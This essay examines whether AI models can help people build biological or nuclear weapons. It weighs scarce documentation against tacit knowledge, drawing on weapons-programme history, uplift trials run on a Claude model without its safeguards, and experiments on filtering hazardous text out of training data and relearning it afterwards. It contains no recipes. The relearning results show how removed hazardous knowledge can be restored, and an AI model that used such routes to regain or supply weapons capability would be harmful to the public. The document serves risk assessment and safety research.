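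Some researchers doubt that induction can go far enough. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot invent new explanatory hypotheses. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when he had few observations to motivate it. Even if Zahavy is right, this limit would do little to protect hazardous fields. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that a model can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, and could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Someone repeating a kind of project that others have completed already knows it can be done, and needs competent deduction and diagnosis much more than a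 new theory of nature.

*InquiTree* (2026) tested models on research problems drawn from 30 papers, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended. Some of the models' apparent scientific reasoning may therefore be memory of the papers. The sample is small, and a publication date is only a rough guide to what a model's training data contains. *InquiTree* nonetheless describes these models, which were current in December 2025, as powerful at retrieving and combining knowledge but weak at going beyond it. Retrieving and combining knowledge may be all a team needs for the 18 documented steps.

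### Stray phrases and neighbouring subjects

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned some French even though its developers had trained it on English pages. It showed a basic command of the language when its prompt included French examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that the English pages occasionally contained a few words of French, for instance in a quoted saying. Radford was the lead author of the original GPT-2 work.

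GPT-2's training data contained fragments of French, so this case doesn't show a model inferring what no document states, although people sometimes cite it that way. It shows that counting the documents on a subject can badly understate how much a model is trained on it, because useful sentences may appear in documents about something else. Training on English probably helped too, because French shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with English.

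Rathi and Radford also removed the fragments in their own experiment. They filtered medical material out of educational web text token by token, kept text on related subjects such as biology, and trained small models on the result. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The models' performance in biology did not noticeably suffer. They had evidently not learned enough medicine from biology to answer the exam questions.

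This is strong evidence that neighbouring subjects won't always fill a gap. It's less clear how far it applies to leading commercial models, which are much larger and can reason at length. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, so size alone may not fill the gap. Medical exams also demand many specific facts, and a model might more easily work out a hazardous step that depends more on method.

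Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) removed a subject more drastically in *Introducing talkie*, by leaving out nearly everything written after 1930. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on older English books, newspapers, journals and patents, and tested it and smaller models of the same kind on writing Python programs. The models were given a few example programs and 100 tries at each problem. They solved a few, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

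Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. The older-text models improved slowly with size, but even their modest results may be partly due to modern text that slipped into the training data, since the largest one had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a similar limit in arithmetic. Models about the size of GPT-2 struggled with the number zero when their training data left it out, even if they had first trained on ordinary language. But models with that language training needed only about half as many examples of zero as the others to reach the same accuracy.

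If the same holds in hazardous fields, which nobody has shown, a model trained on adjacent literature would still need some text on the subject itself, but less of it. That would fit GPT-2's French, where a little text had a large effect, and Rathi and Radford's medical result, where the filter had removed nearly all the medical text. It would also make it hard to judge from outside whether a subject's documentation is too scarce, because a few passages might be enough for a model trained on the surrounding science but too few for a model without that training.

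### Designs on paper

In spring 1964, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested the same idea on people by asking two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from open literature alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but no classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

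The laboratory had planned for the Nth Country Experiment to take one year, but it took three. Officials judged it a success. The National Security Archive (2025) has published a State Department notice that credits the physicists with "a workable nuclear weapons design".

The experiment is unusually direct evidence for the inference argument, because the physicists reached a design without the relevant expertise, which governments had withheld. But it was a single trial with exceptional people. The laboratory placed all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and James Frank, who edited its report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Most of the report is still secret, so outsiders can't judge the design. A model that has read the same literature may not reason as well as these three did, or be able to keep a project on course for three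 years.

More importantly, nobody built the physicists' design, and its only test was hypothetical. Of the 20 steps, they may have completed all those that consist of thinking but none of the others. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material, the nuclear material that a bomb needs, the greatest barrier to proliferation, and reading cannot provide it. Frank also argued that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to pass on. Historical weapons programmes help to test this claim.

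*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an exercise with a program that proposes new molecules. Drug designers use toxicity data to steer such programs away from harmful compounds. Urbina and colleagues reversed that aim, and the program used data gathered to make medicines safer to propose molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The program was not a language model, so the exercise does not show how much a chatbot can infer from text. Proposing a molecule is also different from making it, and the predicted effects may turn out to be wrong.

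Anthropic has run a closer equivalent with language models, again on paper. It gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures.

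Both groups could search the public internet, so at least part of the gain probably came from the model selecting and explaining information that was already available. That supports the view that existing literature contains more than most people can extract without help. But the volunteers never had to carry out their plans. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, because real attempts also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

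## The case that the missing part is practical skill

Some scholars of weapons programmes think both arguments pay too much attention to documents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that even a detailed protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, leaves out its authors' tacit knowledge. She considers acquiring this knowledge, and creating the organisation needed to build it up, a bigger obstacle than access to information or technology.

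She also points out that people have been predicting since the 1980s that some new technology would let untrained people make biological weapons. They predicted it of DNA synthesis and gene editing before AI. Those predictions failed, which is a reason for caution about the one for AI, though none of the earlier technologies could answer a user's questions.

### Programmes that had the documents

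Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce the weapon from them. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's own equipment and conditions took three more years, bringing the total to five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. This case is persuasive because the factory had the documents and the backing of a state, and lacked little besides practical skill.

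Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers what she and a colleague learned from questioning former American and Soviet bioweapons staff, including technicians and managers. At one Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, leading civilian virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from an older institute. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the microbes they were using. Skill with one microbe helped little with another, so a programme that switched microbes after a failure had to start learning again.

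She asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could do what he had done, and he first said it would be easy. Then she had him go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else a newcomer would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. People evidently forget how much they had to learn, although interviewees also tend to report difficulties when asked about them.

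The figures of five years and two decades measure how long state programmes took to meet their own standards, and somebody with lower standards might have stopped sooner. The Americans had also started with no weapons expertise.

In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, a team that works together for years builds up not only individual skill but also communal knowledge, which no single member has in full and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't take their skills abroad. She initially thought this sensible, but later concluded that at some institutes the payments had kept whole teams in practice, and that a practised team was more dangerous than a few scattered experts.

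Such teams are especially hard to build in secret. To avoid detection, secret programmes divide their staff into groups that know little about each other's work, so know-how spreads poorly. The usual example of a failed secret programme is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Abi Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, reports that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and that its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult still harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax from a rooftop.

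### Copying the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They argued that if countries stopped designing these weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

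Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the main cases. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, at first expected design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, which several of its scientists had helped to build. It too took longer than the original project, and its final design was noticeably different.

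Both countries had to produce nuclear material as well as design a bomb, so these dates measure more than design skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country ruined by war took a massive effort. They also interviewed designers at two American weapons laboratories, who by then used computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs had not replaced human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

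MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. That makes their argument easier to reconcile with the Nth Country Experiment, in which three physicists produced a design on paper without classified information. Tacit knowledge may matter much more for a reliable, modern weapon than for a crude one.

People can also acquire some of this practical skill in peaceful work. *Comment on "Learning to Build the Bomb"* (2008) summarises an article in which Alisa Carrigan argued that some of South Africa's weapons scientists and engineers had learned enough from civilian academic training in the United States and Europe. Such training can provide practical skill, much as adjacent literature can provide written knowledge. Carrigan's example is in some tension with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that civilian expertise doesn't translate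 easily into weapons work, although the two concern different fields.

### Learning from manuals

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) applied the same idea to terrorists who try to learn online. He used the Greek words *techne* for the abstract technical knowledge found in manuals and *mētis* for the practical sense that comes from experience. He argued that the internet spreads plenty of *techne* but very little *mētis*, and suggested this as one likely reason why Islamist terrorists had made so little use of it for training.

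He was writing about static pages and videos, years before anyone could describe a failed attempt to a chatbot and ask what went wrong. A model that answers such questions comes closer to a teacher than a manual does. But its information about the attempt is limited to what the user describes or shows, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners can't tell when the model's advice is wrong.

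### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

How much of this know-how a model could ever learn depends on why nobody has written it down. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided it into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. They may not have bothered, or may not have realised that others needed to know.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
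- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and people pick it up by living or working among others.

A model can learn relational knowledge from text as soon as the text exists. If one scientist mentions half of a useful trick in passing and another mentions the rest, a model that has read both could put them together. A developer could also pay experts to write down what they know.

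Somatic knowledge, unlike knowledge that people can put into words, comes from physical practice. A model can learn many facts about using a pipette, the tool laboratories use to measure small amounts of liquid, but the model's user still has to practise. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes roughly this division. It predicts that AI assistants will help with small, undocumented protocol changes that people can put into words, but will have little effect on muscle memory.

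It is harder to say whether models can learn collective knowledge from text. Language models have learned Collins's own example, the rules of language, extremely well this way, but they had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and a single laboratory's shared habits are hardly written down at all. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* also expects models to help with communal knowledge, its term for combining expertise from many fields. A model that has read widely in all of them may well do that, but it can't learn from text alone what one team worked out together and never recorded.

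A single technique can involve more than one kind of practical skill. In the podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells a story from laser research about Soviet physicists who reported measurements of sapphire crystals so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Cold War, one of the Soviet physicists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The group had hung the crystal from a thread greased with oil from human skin instead of animal fat.

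That secret fits into one sentence, so it was relational, and any model trained on enough copies of it could repeat it. But the British physicists, who now knew the secret and had watched somebody use it, still needed about a year of practice to get the same results. She thinks the demonstration also mattered because people persist through many failures when they have seen that success is possible.

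### The reply from Brent and McKelvey

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring for two reasons. The assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can't easily put into words, and they rely on tests that overlook how much a model could help both beginners and people who already have some skill.

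*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, explains Brent and McKelvey's reasoning. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that matters to a technical project and can't be easily articulated. Once someone puts it into words, it is no longer tacit. They break it down into separate capabilities and argue that each could be made explicit, so a model might be able to give guidance on it. They call what such a project needs "elements of success", which include obtaining materials as well as carrying out procedures.

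Brent and McKelvey's main human example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned from the internet, yet he completed a difficult, multistage project from first idea to working device. They claim this work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work.

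To gather evidence on AI, they discussed a demanding virology procedure with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the guidance accurate. They recommend new tests that cover every element of success, although in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they conceded that it might already be too late for such tests to do much good.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), one of the reassuring assessments, concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. But it gave reasons besides a shortage of hands-on skill. It said that access to information is only one part of a longer chain, and that nobody had good evidence on how that access affects the rest. Refuting the claim about hands-on skill would not refute those other reasons.

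### Objections to their cases

The Norwegian is known to researchers because he succeeded. Suppose that 100 untrained people attempt a hard project and each has a 2% chance of completing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A famous success is therefore compatible with an obstacle that stops 98 people out of 100. It does show that untrained people can sometimes manage such work, and a 98% failure rate may not reassure a government worried about a single catastrophic attack.

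The histories of state programmes have a selection problem too. There have been few such programmes, and each had bad management, secrecy or political interference as well as missing skills. Nobody can rerun the Soviet programme with better managers to see how much the skills mattered. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting under Olvera's essay, called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat, and thought basic technique was enough for most of the work Olvera describes as delicate.

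Success in chemistry may also be a poor guide to success in biology. Olvera explains that trace contamination usually makes no difference in chemistry, whereas in biology a stray microbe can multiply and ruin the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly emphasises that living material is unpredictable. Brent and McKelvey compare complexity, which differs from unpredictability because a long procedure can be predictable and a short one can fail for reasons that nobody has measured.

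Aum offers a rough comparison between chemistry and biology because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. Its anthrax attack harmed nobody, but the cult also made a nerve agent, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, an American military research centre, cites the subway attack as evidence of how little the cult achieved with its scientists and money. It was still more than the cult achieved in biology. One organisation's record can't settle the matter, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume a result from chemistry also holds in biology.

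The Norwegian probably relied on tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show him choosing between alternatives, working around practical limits and repeatedly finding out why something had gone wrong. These skills seem a lot like Kenney's *mētis*, and the Norwegian acquired them by practising alone. His case is good evidence that a determined person can do without a teacher, but much weaker evidence that written instructions are enough.

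Some of the disagreement is about words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge as a set of tips that better tools could turn into text, which is only one of its forms. In Collins's terms, Brent and McKelvey have a strong argument about relational knowledge and a much weaker one about the other two kinds. A definition can also make the opposite view impossible to disprove. If tacit knowledge is whatever nobody can put into words, then anything useful that a model manages to explain was never tacit. Li and colleagues count knowing how to troubleshoot an experiment as tacit knowledge, yet test it with written questions. It would be clearer to ask which parts of a task a person can do after reading good advice.

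### A competent model and a successful user

A model can be competent in a hazardous field even if the person using it fails. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's histories are mostly about people, and the factory in Kazakhstan had the documents, so its difficulties aren't evidence of what happens to a model that has never read them. Brent and McKelvey's conversations do provide evidence about models. Accurate guidance on a procedure is evidence that a model has learned it, but laboratory trials are needed to find out whether a beginner could follow that guidance.

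Suppose the model has to give correct advice at every step of the 20-step project, and five of the steps also require manual skill. If everything is independent and the user gets one try at each step, the chance of success is the model's accuracy per step to the power of 20, multiplied by the user's success rate on those five steps to the power of five.

| Model's accuracy at each of 20 steps | User's success rate at each of 5 hands-on steps | Chance of completing the project |
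|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 27% |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 74% |

With these invented numbers, an unskilled user with a perfect model does about as well as a skilled user with the weakest one. Improving the model from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 15 percentage points for the unskilled user and 42 for the skilled one. A forecaster who considers only complete beginners could therefore miss most of the added danger.

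Scarce text lowers the numbers in the first column and may delay when a model becomes competent. Missing practical skill lowers the numbers in the second column and delays when a person succeeds. The two delays don't simply add up, because people can practise on ordinary laboratory work while models improve. A trained biologist may need only a better model, while a beginner who already has a good one may need only practice. Good advice can also shorten the practice by helping the user work out what went wrong.

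In offensive cyber operations, the distinction almost disappears because a model that can run commands on a computer doesn't need a person to carry out the work. Once the model is competent, the user may have little left to learn.

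## What models lose when hazardous text is removed from training

People's practical skill limits what they can do with a model. Researchers can test how missing text affects the model itself by training two models that are alike except that one's training data leaves out documents on a chosen subject. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on scarcity, and it directly measures the delay that scarcity causes.

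Outsiders can't tell what filtering achieves in commercial models because they have no otherwise identical, unfiltered versions for comparison. For example, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by reusing filters it had made for its earlier model GPT-4o.

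Removing documents shortens the corpus, and a model trained on less text will probably do worse at everything. To keep the filtered and unfiltered models comparable, researchers replace what they remove, either by drawing more documents from a larger pool or by repeating some of the remaining ones.

### Exam scores

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested removing text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. They used a small language model to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered corpus and another on an unfiltered corpus with the same number of documents.

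The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. The team calls this a 33% reduction, which sounds like far more than 2.9 percentage points. The difference comes from the 25% that a model would earn by guessing, which no filter can take away:

(33.7 − 25) − (30.8 − 25) = 2.9

2.9 / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Assuming a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know an answer, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. The filter therefore removed about a third of what little relevant knowledge the model had. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could plausibly be from about 28% to 39%. The team describes the model only as medium-sized.

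At the chosen filtering threshold, performance in general knowledge, coding and ordinary science did not drop significantly. When the filter removed too much text, performance dropped most in chemistry and biology.

One filter used a much larger model to check the documents that the small model flagged, because the larger model had been the best at recognising harmful documents in preliminary tests. The model trained on the resulting corpus still scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the preliminary tests were misleading because they used documents that a language model had written to order, which differ from real training documents. A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore weak evidence that its model has less hazardous knowledge.

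O'Brien and colleagues found larger effects in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strong filter used keywords alone and removed 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in the later, science-heavy stage of training. A weaker version added a second check for documents flagged in the later stage, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%.

The team tested the models in two formats. One was the usual multiple-choice exam, without the questions that other models had guessed from the options alone. In the other, known as a cloze test, the model never saw the options together. The researchers measured how probable the model found each answer on its own and counted the most probable as its choice. Guessing earns 25% in both formats, so the calculation used for Anthropic's result works here too:

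| Format | Filter | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Strong | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| Multiple choice | Weaker | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| Cloze | Strong | 36.3% | 24.4% | All of it |
| Cloze | Weaker | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |

In this study, the strong filter reduced scores on hazardous knowledge to chance in the cloze format, though people often summarise the result as if it applied to every format. When the models could see the answer options, they kept half or more of their lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at eliminating bad answers, and some may come from real but partial knowledge, enough to recognise an answer but not to produce it.

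Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. In their summary for general readers, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised that removing roughly a tenth of the data did so little damage to unrelated knowledge.

The design favours a large effect on hazardous knowledge, because the keywords came from papers associated with the benchmark's questions. A company that filters its training data to prevent real misuse has no such guide to what an attacker will ask.

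### Compute slowdown

Exam scores are a poor way to compare models of different sizes, since small models do so badly that a filter has nothing to reduce. Rathi and Radford ran into this problem when they removed medicine, their harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To compare all the sizes, they measured how well each model predicted the text of medical articles and converted the result into computation:

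compute slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict the subject equally well

A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation.

That was roughly the slowdown for the 1.8-billion-parameter model when the researchers removed whole documents about medicine. When they instead removed medical words and phrases wherever they occurred, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold. The gap reflects how much medical text remains in documents about other subjects, such as an article on farming that mentions food poisoning or a biography that describes its subject's illness.

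The models' written answers to health questions got worse too. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in one passage and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Removing whole documents harmed the answers less than removing words and phrases did.

Both slowdowns are easy to overinterpret. Training computation grows with roughly the square of model size when developers lengthen training in proportion to size, as Rathi and Radford did. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the filtered model matches an unfiltered one about 5.5 times smaller, with around 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with around 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main comparison had 61 million, so the larger figure seems to rely on extrapolating below the sizes the researchers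 trained. The filter was clearly very effective, but the exact slowdown is uncertain.

Prediction also improves very slowly with computation, so a modest difference in error corresponds to a very large slowdown. If error were inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.05 (an illustrative exponent), a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% more error and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56% more. The number of years a slowdown represents depends on how quickly developers increase computation.

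The filtered models scored slightly lower on biology exams but no lower on exams in other sciences or the humanities. Of the subjects the researchers tried to preserve, biology is the closest to the removed text. These results fit the scarcity view's prediction that missing text harms recall of specific facts more than general understanding.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that both slowdowns grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw a similar pattern in larger models and in subjects closer to the hazardous fields. The team, mostly at AE Studio and working with Anthropic, was developing GRAM, a method that adds a small removable module to a model for each sensitive subject. Deleting a module should have the same effect as never having trained the model on that subject. To check this, the researchers also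 trained ordinary filtered models, which provide the relevant evidence here.

They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on web text, computer code and scientific papers. Specialised material on four subjects made up about 1% of the total. For the comparison across sizes, they kept the virology papers but removed the papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They also removed code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a specialised skill.

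Roland and colleagues' measure, the compute ratio, is roughly the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.5 means a filtered model predicts a subject only as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training. The ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while the ratio for general text and virology stayed close to 1. Roland and colleagues suggest that when a small model improves on any subject, it is mostly learning ordinary language, which any text can teach it. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further progress must come from specialised text. They call this explanation speculation, and they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

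A widening gap is easily mistaken for a model that has stopped improving. Suppose the unfiltered models' error falls in proportion to 1/C^a, where C is computation, and the filtered models' error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/C^b, with b smaller than a. Setting the two errors equal gives:

compute slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the slowdown by ten, but the filtered model still improves as much as an unfiltered one would with a tenfold increase. Roland and colleagues likewise caution that the larger models in their own results were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

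For forecasting dangerous capabilities, how much a filtered model knows matters more than how far it trails an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If some fixed amount of knowledge is enough to make a model dangerous, the filtered model may eventually reach it even as the gap widens.

### How much text has to go

The open web contains a little hazardous text, so it matters whether models perform worse when they train on only a little of it or only when they train on almost none. The experiments on imperfect filters bear on this, although they were designed to answer a different question.

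In one experiment, Roland and colleagues deleted the subject labels from half of the training data. The filter could remove only labelled text, so about half of the specialised text stayed in. With the other half removed, the filtered models still predicted text on those subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish half of a collection of children's stories. When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, the model became noticeably better at the language. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their medical text and found much the same. A small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective, while further errors had less and less effect.

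Models seem to learn far more from the first documents on a subject than from later ones. Even if documentation is quite scarce, a model could therefore learn most of what it would have learned from plentiful documentation. This is a strong reason to doubt that scarce documentation alone would cause a long delay.

A model can reach low prediction error on a subject from a small sample of text, even though evidence suggests that models need many exposures to store a rare fact. Prediction error is an average over the whole subject, including vocabulary and common patterns that even a small sample repeats many times. An isolated number or setting may occur only once in the same sample and not be learned. After partial filtering, a model might therefore write fluently about a subject but get the details wrong.

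### Getting the knowledge back

A model can do badly on a subject because it never learned the subject, or because later training suppressed what it had learned. Researchers can tell these causes apart by measuring how much further training the model needs to do well.

Shilov and colleagues compared suppressing biology knowledge after training with removing biology articles beforehand, using models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The suppressed model needed about 13 million tokens of biology text to perform like an unmodified one, while the model trained without the articles needed about 85 million. The filtered model needed more text because it lacked the knowledge and had to learn it rather than recover it.

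The team also tried a stricter filter, which removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. This raised the number of tokens needed for relearning only to about 92 million. At this small scale, articles on related subjects apparently did little to help the model learn biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested relearning on a larger scale. They report that their filtered models substantially resisted relearning through 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge only after training. They concede that this isn't much training in absolute terms, and it is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge at all.

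In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models were further behind their unfiltered counterparts but needed less new text, relative to their original training, to catch up. So a wide gap between filtered and unfiltered models doesn't necessarily take a correspondingly large effort to close.

The filtered models could also use information they had never learned if it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models the questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still read a technical passage and find the answer in it.

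The researchers deliberately made this test easy, asking for questions that a person without expertise would find trivial with the abstract at hand. It shows that a filtered model can look up a fact, but not that it could combine twenty papers into a workable plan, which may require background the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the same passage may not need the model's help to read it. The result still limits what missing training text can achieve, since a single search may turn up any public fact absent from the corpus.

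### Anthropic's doubts

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had considered filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons information and decided against relying on it. He granted that filtering is attractive because nobody can trick a model into revealing information it doesn't contain, and someone who stole the model wouldn't gain that information either.

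But Anthropic had found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had "relatively small effects" on what its models could do in those fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought further research might improve the results, but that making a model truly unhelpful to a weapons maker would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He doubted the gain in safety would be worth the loss to medicine and other research. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering out the material that teaches models to do this, but found it didn't provide enough assurance.

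His post contained no scores, model sizes or descriptions of the filters. A researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, speaking for himself, replied that such accounts are useful but that people need more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had tested models with textbook questions or with realistic tasks written by experts. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. In his team's work, adding extra text on general biology had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge.

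Wei's account is hard to weigh without answers to those questions. He was in a position to know, and the models he described are much closer to the ones people use than any in the published experiments. But his account also supports a decision his company, Anthropic, had already made. He was explaining why it prefers to use separate models to screen what users ask and what its models answer, rather than remove hazardous text from training.

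Another participant in the discussion wrote that Anthropic had filtered the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, in the hope of keeping the model below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues offer some support for the claim about filtering. They list the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, among the documents in which developers mention filtering for harmful content. They also quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons, so filtering did not settle whether the model was below the threshold. Nobody outside the company knows how much text the filter removed, or how capable the model would have been without it.

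### Why the results may not conflict

Much of the disagreement may be due to how much text each team removed. Wei says the small effects came from filters aimed only at weapons material. The published experiments with large effects removed far more. The O'Brien team's keyword filter took out about a twelfth of all web pages, and Rathi and Radford removed all medical text. Chen and colleagues targeted harmful text more narrowly, and their model kept two-thirds of its accuracy above chance. Their experiment is also the closest to Wei's, since both took place at the same company.

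In the published results, filtering did little harm to general knowledge or neighbouring subjects. But when Wei claimed that broad filtering would make models much less useful to science, he was worried about losing the removed material itself. A model trained without virology might pass a university biology exam and still be a poor assistant to someone developing a vaccine. MMLU mostly tests what a student would know, so it could easily miss that loss.

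Commercial models are also much larger than the ones in these experiments. The trend up to 5 billion parameters suggests that filtering should hurt them more, but there are reasons to expect the trend to reverse at some point. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. A large model may also store facts that are too rare for a small model to store, and infer more of what it hasn't read. No published experiment has tested filtering at the size of the leading commercial models, so Wei's account is almost the only evidence, and it suggests a reversal but doesn't establish one.

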